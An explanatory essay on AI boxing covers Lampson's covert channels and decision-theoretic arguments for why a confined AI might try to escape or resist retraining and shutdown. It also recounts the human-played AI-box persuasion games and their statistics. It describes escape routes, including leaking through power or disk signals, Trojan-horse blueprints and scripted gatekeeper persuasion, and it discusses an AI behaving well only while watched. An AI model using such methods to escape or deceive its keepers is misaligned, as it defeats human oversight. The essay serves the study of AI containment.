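# AI boxing: whether an AI can talk its way out of isolation, and whether more AI projects make an escape likelier

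## What it means to box an AI, and the idea before 2002

An AI box is an isolated computer system, with restricted inputs and outputs, for running an artificial intelligence that people do not yet trust. The idea predates any AI that would need such a box. Computer scientists studied how to confine ordinary programs in the early 1970s, and by the 1990s writers on future AI were debating whether confinement could hold an AI more intelligent than humans. Laboratories now test and train their models in sandboxes, which are software versions of the box.

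The simplest proposal for boxing an AI is to build it on sealed hardware that can affect the outside world only through one line of communication to its programmers, who talk to it by text and let it out once they know it is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, opened a 2002 web page with an imaginary dialogue in which one speaker proposes roughly this. The other replies that securing the box makes no difference, because "Humans are not secure."

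Suppose a company builds a system to design medicines and runs it on one computer in a locked room, with no network connection. That computer is the box. Its screen and keyboard make up a channel, which is any route by which information or effects pass between the box and the world. The power cable is also a channel if the system can vary its power use and someone outside can read the meter. A technician who holds the key to the network cabinet is a gatekeeper, a person who can let the AI out.

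If the system talks the technician into plugging in the cable one night, against company rules, that is an escape. It is equally an escape if the system finds a flaw in its software and gets onto the network with nobody's help. If the directors test the system for a year and then vote to connect it, that is a release: a decision by those in charge to let it act freely. (The line blurs if the system has been working on the directors. Where they meant to keep it in and it argued them out of that policy, it makes sense to speak of an escape, whatever authority they had.)

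*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. The medicine system is an oracle as long as it does only that, and it would stop being one if the company let it order its own chemicals. It would be a superintelligence if it far exceeded the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including law and negotiation, and not only at chemistry.

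Last, an AI is misaligned if it has goals that conflict with what its developers or humanity want. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) retells a real case in which researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it also learned the goal of collecting keys. When it was put somewhere with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

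### Why a system might want to get out

The key collector has no quarrel with anybody. Why would a system like that, or a much more capable one, care where it runs?

The usual explanation for why an AI would try to escape is that getting out would be useful to it, whatever its goal. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012) developed this idea in *The Superintelligent Will* as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

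One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate decimal places of pi. It has no desire to harm people, but it would calculate nothing if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to stop its developers from changing its goal to counting grains of sand, because it would then calculate fewer digits. And more hardware would let it calculate faster. Modest goals do not obviously remove the problem. Bostrom points out that an AI built to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, provided the extra checking had no downside for the AI.

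If the pi calculator is in a box, its keepers can switch it off, retrain it, and decide how much computing power it gets. It would be better off outside in all three respects.

A little decision theory makes the claim more exact and also exposes its limits. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent's situation as a set of lotteries, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes that the agent could bring about by acting one way or another. An agent that maximises expected utility values a situation at the utility of the best lottery in the set. Write B for the lotteries open to the AI inside the box, F for those open to it outside, and u for its utility function. If everything in B is also in F, then

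max u(l) over l in F ≥ max u(l) over l in B

for every possible u, because adding options can never lower a maximum. No final goal whatever would make such an agent worse off outside.

In practice, escape will seldom only add to an AI's options, because an AI that gets out loses any help its keepers would willingly have given it. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank every pair of options an agent might face. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "at least an element of truth" but may have less predictive value than people hope. It is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

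An attempt to escape can also fail. Let the AI's utility be s if it stays put, f if it gets free and c if its keepers catch it trying, with c below s and s below f. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth making only when

p > (s − c) / (f − c).

With s = 0.5, f = 0.9 and c = 0, the AI needs a better than 56 per cent chance of success to make an escape attempt worthwhile. A strong box lowers p, so it reduces the AI's motive to try as well as its opportunity. The AI has most reason to gamble when its keepers are about to change it. If they plan to retrain it next week anyway, so that staying is worth only 0.05 to it, any chance above about 6 per cent is enough.

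Thorstad makes a more fundamental objection, that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful for a goal, since agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI might see everything it could gain by escaping and still stay in its box because it cared what its keepers wanted.

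That seems right, and it means the motive is a possibility that developers have to rule out, though nobody has shown that every advanced AI would have it. But Thorstad mainly argues against a far stronger claim, that AI systems will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Leaving a box requires much less. A system with only mild scruples, or with none about connecting to a network, might do it.

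The proposal's last step is to let the AI out once people are satisfied that it is safe, but good behaviour in the box is weak evidence of how the AI would behave outside. Bostrom notes that an AI with a goal like the pi calculator's may cooperate for as long as cooperation yields more digits, and turn on people as soon as it expects more digits from doing so. Inside a box, with the keepers watching, cooperation is the sensible policy for almost any system, whatever its goals.

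### Through the machine: Lampson's confinement problem

An AI with a reason to leave can go through the machine or through the person. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, draws the distinction: a well-designed physical box would stop an AI from getting out by any means except social engineering, the security trade's term for getting past defences by working on people. For the physical part Armstrong recommends stupid barriers over clever ones. An AI could conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock, but without limbs it could not kick down a wall. (There are mixed cases. A gatekeeper who never opens the box might still build a machine from the AI's blueprint without noticing what else the machine does.)

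Researchers were writing about the technical route long before anyone needed it for AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. A tax program, for example, sees the customer's income. The customer wants the answer without any of the data reaching the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer at least has the bad output to complain about, but if it leaks data, there will generally be no sign of it.

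Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as a file that the program writes where its owner can collect it. Less obviously, the program can hide data in the amounts it charges, since the owner has to see the bill. Restricting the form of the bill cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures. If the operating system prevents one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, the program can also signal by opening and closing a file. An accomplice elsewhere on the computer can read the signal one bit at a time by testing whether the file is free.

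In the subtlest leak, which needs no file, the program alternates between heavy calculation and heavy disk use while the accomplice watches the computer's performance. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but codes from information theory can send a message reliably through any nonzero effect, however small. Lampson called such routes covert channels, meaning channels that nobody intended for passing information.

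Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop all of these leaks. Lampson thought this quite impractical, because even the routine services an operating system provides to every program can leak information. He proposed instead to trust the operating system, confine every untrusted program that the confined one calls, and let the customer dictate what goes into the remaining channels. For covert channels, that could mean slowing the program down or generating unnecessary disk activity to mask the signal. If this takes too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and cap its rate. Lampson also conceded that there is probably no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, which makes it hard to certify that a box is secure.

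AI boxing has all these difficulties and one more, which Lampson's definition excludes. He defines a confined program as one that can pass information to nobody "except its caller". In Lampson's case the caller is the customer, who wants the secret kept, so that channel needs no guarding. In an AI box the caller is the gatekeeper, and the AI would use that same channel to argue for its freedom. Lampson's remedy does not work here either, because a gatekeeper who dictated in advance what the AI could say would have no reason to ask it anything.

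### Through the person: Vinge's prisoner

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, discussed the human side of confinement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He was responding to Eric Drexler, who had written a 1986 book on nanotechnology. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and would be dangerous, but he thought rules or physical confinement would let people examine the machines' results and use them safely.

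Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and compared the AI to a person shut in a house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that within some years of the person's own time, the person could come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.

The prisoner lives through a million days, or about 2,700 years, for each day that passes for the jailers. Armstrong, considering faster hardware, suggests a smaller factor of a thousand and expects even that to improve an AI's social skills considerably, since it would have time to reason out each reply.

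| Time for the jailers | Prisoner 1,000 times faster | Prisoner 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |

The prisoner gains time to prepare but no extra conversation, because the jailers still read and type at their own pace. If a jailer takes a minute over each reply, the prisoner waits nearly two years for it and can spend that time planning its next message. Vinge's "period of years" therefore seems oddly short, since five years for the prisoner is under three minutes for the jailers, enough for a couple of messages at most. The argument is more persuasive if the prisoner has a few centuries, which is an afternoon for the jailers.

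Speed alone is also not enough. Vinge noted that a dog's mind running at high speed might live a thousand years without reaching one human insight, so the thought experiment needs a prisoner that already understands people about as well as people do. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weak superhumanity" and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time (three weeks is some 57,000 years for the prisoner). For minds that are better than ours, and not merely faster, he thought the difference would be profound but hard to describe.

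Vinge asks readers to imagine themselves confined to a house, so his story relies on their own wish to leave. An AI might not share that wish. Applying the story to AI requires a separate reason to think an AI would want to escape, such as Bostrom's argument, which Thorstad doubts.

A boxed AI's advice can free it only if people act on that advice. Ignoring all of it would be quite safe but would defeat the purpose, since people box an AI instead of deleting it because they want something from it, perhaps a medicine or a proof. The more of its advice they follow without being able to check it, the more chances they give it to escape. This is the most durable part of Vinge's argument because it holds however fast the AI thinks. The rest is intuition, since in 1993 he had no case of a confined mind talking its way out and offered no support beyond saying there was "little doubt" that it could.

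Vinge had a different objection to Drexler's other safeguard, building rules into the machine. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than unrestricted versions, and that competition between people would then favour the more dangerous kind. He argued similarly that banning such machines only ensures that someone else gets them first, because their military and economic advantages are so great.

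Vinge's essay leaves two questions open. The first is whether an AI can get out of its box by talk alone when its keeper is determined not to release it. Yudkowsky set out to test this in 2002 by playing the AI himself. The second is how much it matters that there may be many boxes, each with a different keeper, when only one has to fail for an AI to escape.

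## The AI-box experiment: the claim, the rules and the first games, 2002 to 2008

The AI-box experiment is a typed conversation in which one person, the "AI party", plays an AI in a box and tries to persuade another, the "gatekeeper", to let it out. Yudkowsky devised the experiment in 2002, when no AI could converse well enough to play the part itself, and by 2008 he had played the AI in five games.

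### The argument behind it

In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky (2008) traced the experiment to an argument he had already had many times, much like the one in his 2002 dialogue. When he said that a superintelligence would talk its way out, people replied that they found it hard to imagine any words that could make them do something they had firmly decided not to do. Once, he offered to play the AI and to pay $10 if he was still in the box at the end.

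Yudkowsky thought that failing to imagine a persuasive argument proves very little. The brain of someone who can't think of one is "running a search that hasn't yet turned up a path", but a path may still exist. A chess beginner can't predict which move will beat them, since they would guard against it if they could, but a strong player beats them anyway.

The comparison with chess is limited, because a chess player has to move and may have no good move left, whereas the gatekeeper always has one, which is to refuse. The defender of boxing in the dialogue on Yudkowsky's 2002 page says, "No matter what it says, I can always just say no." Both sides accept this, but they disagree about whether the gatekeeper will still want to refuse after hours of talk with something that thinks faster and better than any human.

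Yudkowsky built the rules around two claims that he considered very strong. The AI's side claims that a transhuman, meaning an AI beyond the human level, "can take over a human mind" through typed text alone. The gatekeeper claims to be unable to imagine anything "even a transhuman could say" that would lead to its release.

Disproving one of these claims doesn't prove the other. If a gatekeeper who thought nothing could persuade them releases the AI even once, they were wrong about themselves. But people can open the box for reasons that seem good to them, so even if the AI party won every game, the claim about taking over minds would remain unproved.

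On 6 July 2002 Yudkowsky announced on a mailing list, in *AI-Box Experiments*, that he had run two games. One reader, Michael Wiik, called the idea ridiculous and was not sure what such experiments would prove. Yudkowsky replied that various people planned to build an AI and not let it out until it convinced them that it was Friendly, his term for an AI with goals that are good for humanity. He added that the same people said even a transhuman AI couldn't convince them of anything against their will, and wrote, "The point of the AI-Box experiment is to show that they are wrong."

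Under that plan, a gatekeeper who opens the box because the AI has convinced them is following the procedure. The danger is that the AI has convinced them of something false. In the experiment, the gatekeeper can resolve never to be convinced and stick to it, but a gatekeeper following the plan could not, because they would then never let out a safe AI either.

Another reader, Colin Hales, doubted that anyone would have an AI in a box in the first place if it understood its jailer well enough to win the argument. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but he expected people to keep proposing larger boxes, such as a whole sealed laboratory, or to suggest training an AI with outside exposure and boxing it afterwards. He thought all of this wouldn't matter if humans can't keep the AI in. The experiment therefore assumes that the box itself holds and tests only the person guarding it.

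Yudkowsky wrote that he would also have accepted the opposite result, a game that the AI party could never win, as a legitimate finding. He seems to have conceded more than he needed to. If a human can talk their way out in an evening, a superintelligence presumably can too, but a human's failure is little evidence that a superintelligence would fail.

### Rules that help the gatekeeper

Yudkowsky wrote the protocol after winning the first two games, as a suggestion for how future games should be run. In those two games, he and the gatekeepers had agreed in advance to only two of its rules, that the conversation would last at least two hours and that it would stay secret.

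Some of the rules make the gatekeeper's job easier than it would be with a real AI. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including using bad logic or refusing without giving reasons. They may also drop out of character and tell the AI party that this is only a game. The gatekeeper claims that they can always say no, so requiring a good argument for refusing would make little sense.

The AI party may not offer the gatekeeper anything real. Inside the story the AI can promise "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain", but the person playing it can't offer the gatekeeper $100, get somebody else to offer it, or hire thugs. Yudkowsky called such tactics creative solutions to a different problem from the one he wanted to test. The only real money involved is the handicap, which the AI party pays the gatekeeper for keeping the AI in.

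The ban costs the AI party a good deal. A real AI that offered a cure for a disease might actually have one, whereas the gatekeeper in the game knows that no cure will ever arrive and that nobody will die for want of it. (The gatekeeper also knows that nothing terrible will happen if they give in, which helps the AI party.)

The AI party wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to let the AI go. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question doesn't count. The AI party also doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a complex blueprint for a nanotechnology factory, or grants an internet connection that is nominally read-only but can request any web address. Such requests carry information out, because whoever runs the website can see which address the AI asked for.

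A real AI could use either the blueprint or the connection to escape. Yudkowsky excluded them because he wanted to test whether the AI can change the gatekeeper's mind, and a gatekeeper who lets the AI out by mistake hasn't changed their mind. This makes the AI party's task considerably harder than escaping.

Wiik had also asked what would happen if the AI party lied, perhaps starting when it agreed to the rules. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper decides whether anyone broke them, because the AI wins only if the gatekeeper sends an email saying "I let the AI out". A forbidden bribe could work only if the gatekeeper took it and kept quiet, and Yudkowsky thought that getting such consent "shows something in itself". It might, but it wouldn't show that an AI can get out by talk alone. In 2008 he wrote that he had not bribed the other player or otherwise violated the spirit of the experiment.

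### Rules that help the AI party

The gatekeeper must engage with the AI for at least the minimum time, and Yudkowsky's page forbids turning away from the terminal to listen to classical music. His 2008 post quotes a baffled member of the Something Awful forums who said they could have typed "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. That would keep the AI in, but it wouldn't test whether the AI could persuade someone who read its arguments. Real gatekeepers could hardly ignore the AI either if they wanted its help.

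The gatekeeper must talk with the AI party for at least two hours and can choose to continue for longer. Hal Finney (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, marvelled that anyone could change the mind of an apparently committed person in two hours. Yudkowsky replied that the second game had taken about four. David McFadzean, the gatekeeper in that game, could have stopped after two hours with the AI still in its box and collected $20. He chose to keep talking, and gave in during the next two hours or so. Persuading him to stay may have been a large part of the AI party's task.

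The gatekeeper also can't use events in the role-play to end the conversation before the minimum time is up, for example by arranging to destroy the AI's hardware as soon as it argues for its freedom. But the AI party can concede at any time.

A gatekeeper might also stall by demanding something no human player can produce, such as a cure for cancer. The AI party may then say that it has supplied the cure, and the game continues as if it had. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI party can say that a week has passed.

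The AI party also supplies the results of any simulated test of the AI, so a gatekeeper who inspects the AI's code for hidden goals will hear whatever the AI party wants them to hear. Without such a rule, the gatekeeper could invent a damning result and end the discussion. But the rule removes one of a real keeper's advantages, since real tests sometimes catch problems. The gatekeeper can still refuse to release the AI even if every reported result is good.

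A single gatekeeper decides whether to open the box. The experiment has this design because individuals in the original dispute were making confident predictions about themselves. It also means that the AI party has to persuade only one person, whereas a laboratory could require the consent of several.

Neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both consent. One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that the players then need not worry about being embarrassed by the AI party's tricks or the gatekeeper's obstinacy. When a reader who went by Zero Powers asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky said he also didn't want everyone looking over the transcript and saying it wouldn't have convinced them. People who don't know what happened to the gatekeeper have a harder time persuading themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root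 password", a joke about the password that gives full control of a computer.

Secrecy also had a practical benefit for him, because each new gatekeeper could find out that an earlier one had given in but could not prepare for whatever had worked. Critics have objected ever since that the secrecy withholds the evidence.

### Five games, three releases

| Date | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Outcome |
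|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Nathan Russell | $10, from the AI party if it failed | Released the AI |
| July 2002 | David McFadzean | $20, from the AI party if it failed | Released the AI |
| By 2008 | Third gatekeeper | A larger sum, from the gatekeeper if the AI got out | Released the AI |
| By 2008 | Fourth gatekeeper | A larger sum, from the gatekeeper if the AI got out | Kept the AI in |
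| By 2008 | Fifth gatekeeper | A larger sum, from the gatekeeper if the AI got out | Kept the AI in |

In Yudkowsky's account, the second gatekeeper, McFadzean, was a better-known figure in the community who remembered that the first gatekeeper had given in, but said that the game didn't constitute a proof. Yudkowsky asked McFadzean whether he believed that a transhuman AI couldn't persuade him to let it out, which was the claim Yudkowsky wanted to refute. McFadzean thought seriously about this and answered that he couldn't imagine anything it could say that would do so. They then settled on the $20.

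The wins astonished people who heard about them. In forum comments that Yudkowsky quotes, one person couldn't imagine anybody being so convincing with no tangible incentive to offer, and another wondered whether the tests were fakes. Others supposed that he must have threatened to destroy the world once he got out, or offered the gatekeeper a trillion dollars. Yudkowsky pointed out that a gatekeeper would probably just keep saying no to either. His only public hint was that he "just did it the hard way", without a clever special trick.

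People then began to offer him thousands of dollars (his example is $5,000) if he could convince them to let him out. He was tempted by the money and accepted three more challenges after checking that the challengers could afford to lose. He won the first and lost the next two.

In 2002 Yudkowsky paid the gatekeeper the price of a meal if he failed, but in the later games the gatekeeper paid if Yudkowsky succeeded. Under both arrangements, releasing the AI left the gatekeeper worse off by the amount of the stake, but $5,000 is 500 times as much as Russell gave up.

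The later gatekeepers also held different beliefs. Yudkowsky thought they were curious to see what would happen, rather than sincerely convinced that even a transhuman AI would fail to persuade them. He had set out to refute people who were sure of themselves, yet two of these three apparently less certain gatekeepers kept him in the box. The money may explain this, but five games are too few to separate its effect from differences between the players.

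According to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*, which is generally scornful of Yudkowsky, Russell Wallace was one of the two who held out. He could use any means of resistance the protocol allowed, including dropping out of character. He wrote afterwards that he had nonetheless seriously considered whether to let the AI out, though he was never "on the verge of doing it".

Yudkowsky stopped after the second defeat. He had made a desperate effort and lost anyway, and it wrecked him for that day and the next. The reason he gave was "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose." Playing the AI evidently took more than reciting a prepared argument, and it put pressure on the persuader as well as the person resisting.

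### Justin Corwin's trials

Justin Corwin played the AI far more often than Yudkowsky did. The Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on a site for AI safety research, credits him with 26 experiments. Corwin approached his subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had come to him. Corwin also set no time limit.

Both differences probably helped Corwin. People who volunteer as gatekeeper are likely to be unusually confident that they can refuse, whereas the people Corwin recruited may have had no view on the matter. Having no time limit let him keep going with anyone who was wavering, although Yudkowsky's rules also let a willing gatekeeper stay past the minimum time.

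The Alignment Forum's page combines both men's results, reporting that they talked their way out on many occasions but not all. Corwin's own success rate is therefore unclear, since Yudkowsky's three wins in five would fit that description by themselves. Corwin's trials matter mainly because they showed that someone other than Yudkowsky could get gatekeepers to open the box.

### Variants that people proposed

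The first results surprised Finney, but he had doubts about the gatekeepers. They said they were firmly committed to keeping the AI in, but he wondered why they wanted to and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game and offer reasons for keeping the box shut. Readers of the published conversation could judge the gatekeeper's commitment for themselves, and a change of mind would be much more impressive.

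Under this suggestion, the game itself would still have been secret. Yudkowsky called it a very interesting point and said he would propose it the next time he set up the experiment. In his account of the three later games, he mentions a check on the challengers' finances but no public questioning.

Anders Sandberg (2002), who later co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, suggested in the same discussion that a group could run the experiment as a role-playing game. A background story would give the players a stronger motive to keep the AI in. A committee could replace the lone gatekeeper, perhaps with other players as the public. They would all sit together while the AI spoke to them through a computer link. Sandberg thought people meeting face to face would interact faster, and often in more complex ways, than people typing to each other.

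Yudkowsky was interested but asked him to label any such results as role-playing. He said that both sides in a role-playing game should have a fair chance of winning, whereas the experiment was an attempt to answer a question. He suspected that a role-playing version should also let the AI get out by planting a Trojan horse, something that looks harmless but hides a means of escape. His own protocol doesn't count that as a win for the AI party.

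Sandberg disagreed that a good role-playing session needs winners and losers. He thought the point would be to understand the situation, as it would be for people studying a real AI. He accepted the Trojan horse within limits. The AI could only exchange information, so it might give the humans computer code and suggest that they run it, but it could not run the code itself or stop them from examining it for years. A player also could not simply declare that the AI used vibrations in its voice to fire the right neurons in the gatekeeper's brain.

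In some ways this version is closer to a real box than Yudkowsky's is. It would count the mistakes that his rules ignore, and it would give the keepers time, company and a chance to check what the AI gave them. Its results would also be harder to interpret, because an escape might come from persuasion, from bad code review or from a game master's ruling on what the code did.

In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a forum for the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase*, Byzantine Laser suggested giving control of the AI's links to the outside world to people who have little or no contact with it. The AI would then have to persuade someone to persuade someone else. Another member compared the person talking to the AI to a prison psychologist, who interacts with prisoners all the time but never gets the keys to their cells.

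Yudkowsky later described a version that is much harder for the AI party. The gatekeeper can end the game at any time by typing "AI DESTROYED", and has told friends beforehand that they will do so as soon as it starts. The AI party may prepare one sentence to send at the start. Yudkowsky had not played this version, but he thought he would have a decent chance against a gatekeeper who believed they could keep a superhuman AI in a box, if anyone offered stakes high enough to make him play again.

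## Later games and what the record can show

After Yudkowsky gave up playing the AI, other people took the part, and several described their games in more detail than he had. Most accounts appeared on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI that Yudkowsky founded, and most of the players go only by their online names. In nine games between 2013 and about 2024, four gatekeepers opened the box.

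### Tuxedage's games in 2013

A LessWrong member called Tuxedage played the AI in five of those nine games. Tuxedage lost the first, in January 2013, to a gatekeeper called Leotal, who held out for six hours, according to a later opponent. Tuxedage hated losing and swore never to play again, but returned seven months later.

Tuxedage reported two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), but only one was an escape. Tuxedage won the other as gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider, who played the AI to test a belief that getting out would be easy. Halfway through, Tuxedage started trying to talk the AI into staying in its box, and after an hour and 20 minutes Fjoelsvider conceded.

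The gatekeeper who opened the box was SoundLogic, who had won all his earlier games. He paid $20 to play and another $40 when he lost. Tuxedage had also changed the rules to require gatekeepers to consider what the AI party writes, reply to it and do nothing else. Yudkowsky's protocol forbids the gatekeeper to stop talking to the AI, but Tuxedage thought a gatekeeper could still type "k" after every message while chatting to other people.

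That change helped Tuxedage, whose plan depended on pace. Before the game, Tuxedage studied SoundLogic's opinions and personality, partly from second-hand information. The resulting script listed 30 to 40 possible approaches, some logical and some emotional, of which at most seven or eight would fit into the time. Tuxedage ordered them so that each prepared SoundLogic for the next, and moved between them too quickly for SoundLogic to think any of them through. SoundLogic gave in before Tuxedage had used the strongest.

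Readers later asked SoundLogic whether he stood by his decision, and after a fair bit of thought he said he did not. He said the decision had lasted too long to be a momentary lapse, and that Tuxedage had perhaps induced a "let the AI out of the box phase". If so, a rule making him wait a few days before acting might have kept the AI in the box. The experiment can't test such a rule, because the AI party can skip any waiting period.

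So many people then asked to play that Tuxedage accepted the two highest bids, partly to find out whether the win had been luck. The stakes were $300 to play and $750 if the AI got out. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3* (2013), Tuxedage described losing both games.

The first of these gatekeepers, Alexei, had written on the forum that it was "not that hard to say no!" He worried about loopholes, so the players agreed that he, not the AI party, would decide the facts of the imaginary world. If the AI party argued that people were dying every day without its help, Alexei could answer that in this world nobody died. He won, holding out for two and a half hours before he had to leave. He thought he had come close to losing a couple of times and would have lost under the usual rules. He also decided that being unable to think of a persuasive argument was a terrible way to estimate his chance of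 being persuaded, a point Yudkowsky had made in 2008.

The other gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, had read Tuxedage's earlier posts and knew about the script. He used this knowledge to mislead Tuxedage, who tried the wrong approaches and noticed the deception only halfway through. The game lasted five hours. The gatekeeper said there was a large chance he would have given in if the posts had been less detailed.

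Before these two games, Tuxedage estimated a 90 per cent chance of beating Alexei and an 85 per cent chance of beating the anonymous gatekeeper, though the first estimate came before the rule change. If both estimates had been right, Tuxedage would have had only a 1.5 per cent chance of losing both games, as happened. Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2 per cent chance of winning and the anonymous gatekeeper gave less than 1 per cent, but both said afterwards that they had nearly lost.

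Tuxedage later beat a different anonymous gatekeeper and reported an overall record of three wins and three losses. One of those wins was as gatekeeper, so Tuxedage won two of five games as the AI.

### Games by other players

*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) is the most open account of a release, and pinkgothic published most of the conversation. Pinkgothic, a keen text role-player from outside LessWrong, expected to lose. The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, was a regular role-playing partner who put the AI's chance at 0 per cent and planned to use up as much of the time as he could. They played by Tuxedage's rules for two and a half hours, with no money involved.

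As planned, pinkgothic appealed to Tarwedge's compassion by playing an AI that suffered from its confinement. Tarwedge asked most of the questions for the first two hours. Pinkgothic thought this was a disaster, but it drew him into his part and made it harder for him to step outside the story and refuse.

At the start, pinkgothic said that the AI would lose if it was still in the box at 19:18. Tarwedge let it out about two minutes after that, because he hadn't thought to check the time. Games may run over time, so the release can still count, but the AI would have lost if he had checked.

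Alexandra Surdina, a colleague of pinkgothic's and a member of the LessWrong community, reviewed the game as a neutral third party and accepted it as a win. Before the game, pinkgothic had proposed a background story in which the gatekeeper's own competent staff had built the AI, and Surdina's one reservation was that this might have made Tarwedge more trusting. Tarwedge's computer also restarted, which left a gap in the log that the players filled from memory.

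Another AI party, Double, tried a much cruder tactic and lost. In the game described in *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, Double threatened to make the rest of the session so unpleasant that the gatekeeper would rather give in. The gatekeeper, DaemonicSigil, replied "Acknowledged", and Double, who had been bluffing, eventually forfeited. Again there was no money at stake. One reader pointed out that a real gatekeeper would turn away and call for the AI to be shut down, whereas the rules required this one to stay. Double, who had used the tactic in order to win, agreed that it went against the spirit of the experiment. A success would therefore have counted as a win for the AI side without being evidence about real boxes.

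DaemonicSigil guessed that the threat would work on 15 per cent of LessWrong's members. Double concluded that even a mediocre strategy eventually wins if played often enough, but decided not to play six more games to prove it.

datawitch, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* (about 2024), described losing to a housemate called Ra. They typed to each other from separate rooms for about four hours. They left out the usual $20 because it would have meant nothing to datawitch, a well-paid software engineer, and Ra could not have afforded a sum that did. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose, and had planned to admit that the AI was right, if need be, and stubbornly refuse to release it anyway. When a reader asked whether the same approach would work a second time, with full knowledge and time to prepare, datawitch answered yes, and probably faster. SoundLogic's change of heart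 is encouraging for anyone designing a box, and this answer is not.

Tarwedge, datawitch and, in 2002, McFadzean had already held out for the required time, so any of them could have won by ending the conversation. Tuxedage blamed the loss to Alexei partly on Alexei's prompt departure and resolved to play only gatekeepers with at least four hours free. But Leotal and the anonymous gatekeeper both stayed much longer and still kept the AI in.

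### Counting the games

| Date | AI party | Gatekeeper | Cost to the gatekeeper of a release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | Leotal | – | Kept the AI in |
| 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | None | Kept the AI in |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $40 | Released the AI |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $750 | Kept the AI in |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $750 | Kept the AI in |
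| After September 2013 | Tuxedage | A second anonymous player | – | Released the AI |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None | Released the AI |
| By about 2024 | Double | DaemonicSigil | None | Kept the AI in |
| About 2024 | Ra | datawitch | None | Released the AI |

Yudkowsky won three games out of five, but five games are too few to estimate with any precision how often he would win in the long run. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for his chance of winning a game runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. If his true chance were 15 per cent, he would still win three or more games out of five about one time in 40, and if it were 95 per cent, he would win three or fewer about as rarely. Any chance between those two is consistent with his record. For Tuxedage's two wins in five, the interval is about 5 to 85 per cent.

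Adding Yudkowsky's games to the later ones gives seven releases in 14 games, with an interval of 23 to 77 per cent. This interval is narrower, but combining the games assumes that a $10 game between near-strangers and a game between housemates had the same chance of ending in release. The total also leaves out Corwin's 26 trials, because his success rate is unclear.

The interval accounts only for chance. It also depends on the games being a fair sample, which they plainly aren't, because the players picked each other. Tuxedage selected gatekeepers by how much they would pay. Of the two most recent games that ended in a release, one was between regular role-players and the other between housemates. Tuxedage advises gatekeepers never to play against a friend, because a friend knows them better and has more of their sympathy.

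People also have little reason to report a dull win as gatekeeper. One reader of datawitch's post had won in that role without writing it up, and wondered whether others had done the same. Another had won "with ease" against a friend in about 2015. SoundLogic's earlier victories were also of this kind. If there were 21 such unreported games, counting them would lower the AI side's success rate from 50 to 20 per cent, but nobody knows how many there were.

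Some releases have also been overlooked. Tuxedage believed that only Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI, although Corwin had done so years before. Tuxedage's readers supplied another case, relaying a message from an AI player who said this belief was wrong. At least one reported win seems to be only a rumour. A reader of pinkgothic's post mentioned a published argument that had "apparently won once", but someone who had evidently used it replied that it hadn't.

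### What a fictional release is worth

Sceptics mainly complain that opening an imaginary box has no consequences. One of datawitch's readers said datawitch obviously knew Ra was not a malign superintelligence, and asked how letting Ra out could show what datawitch would do with a real one. Another suspected that gatekeepers don't really care about keeping the AI in, or even want it to get out so that people will take AI safety more seriously.

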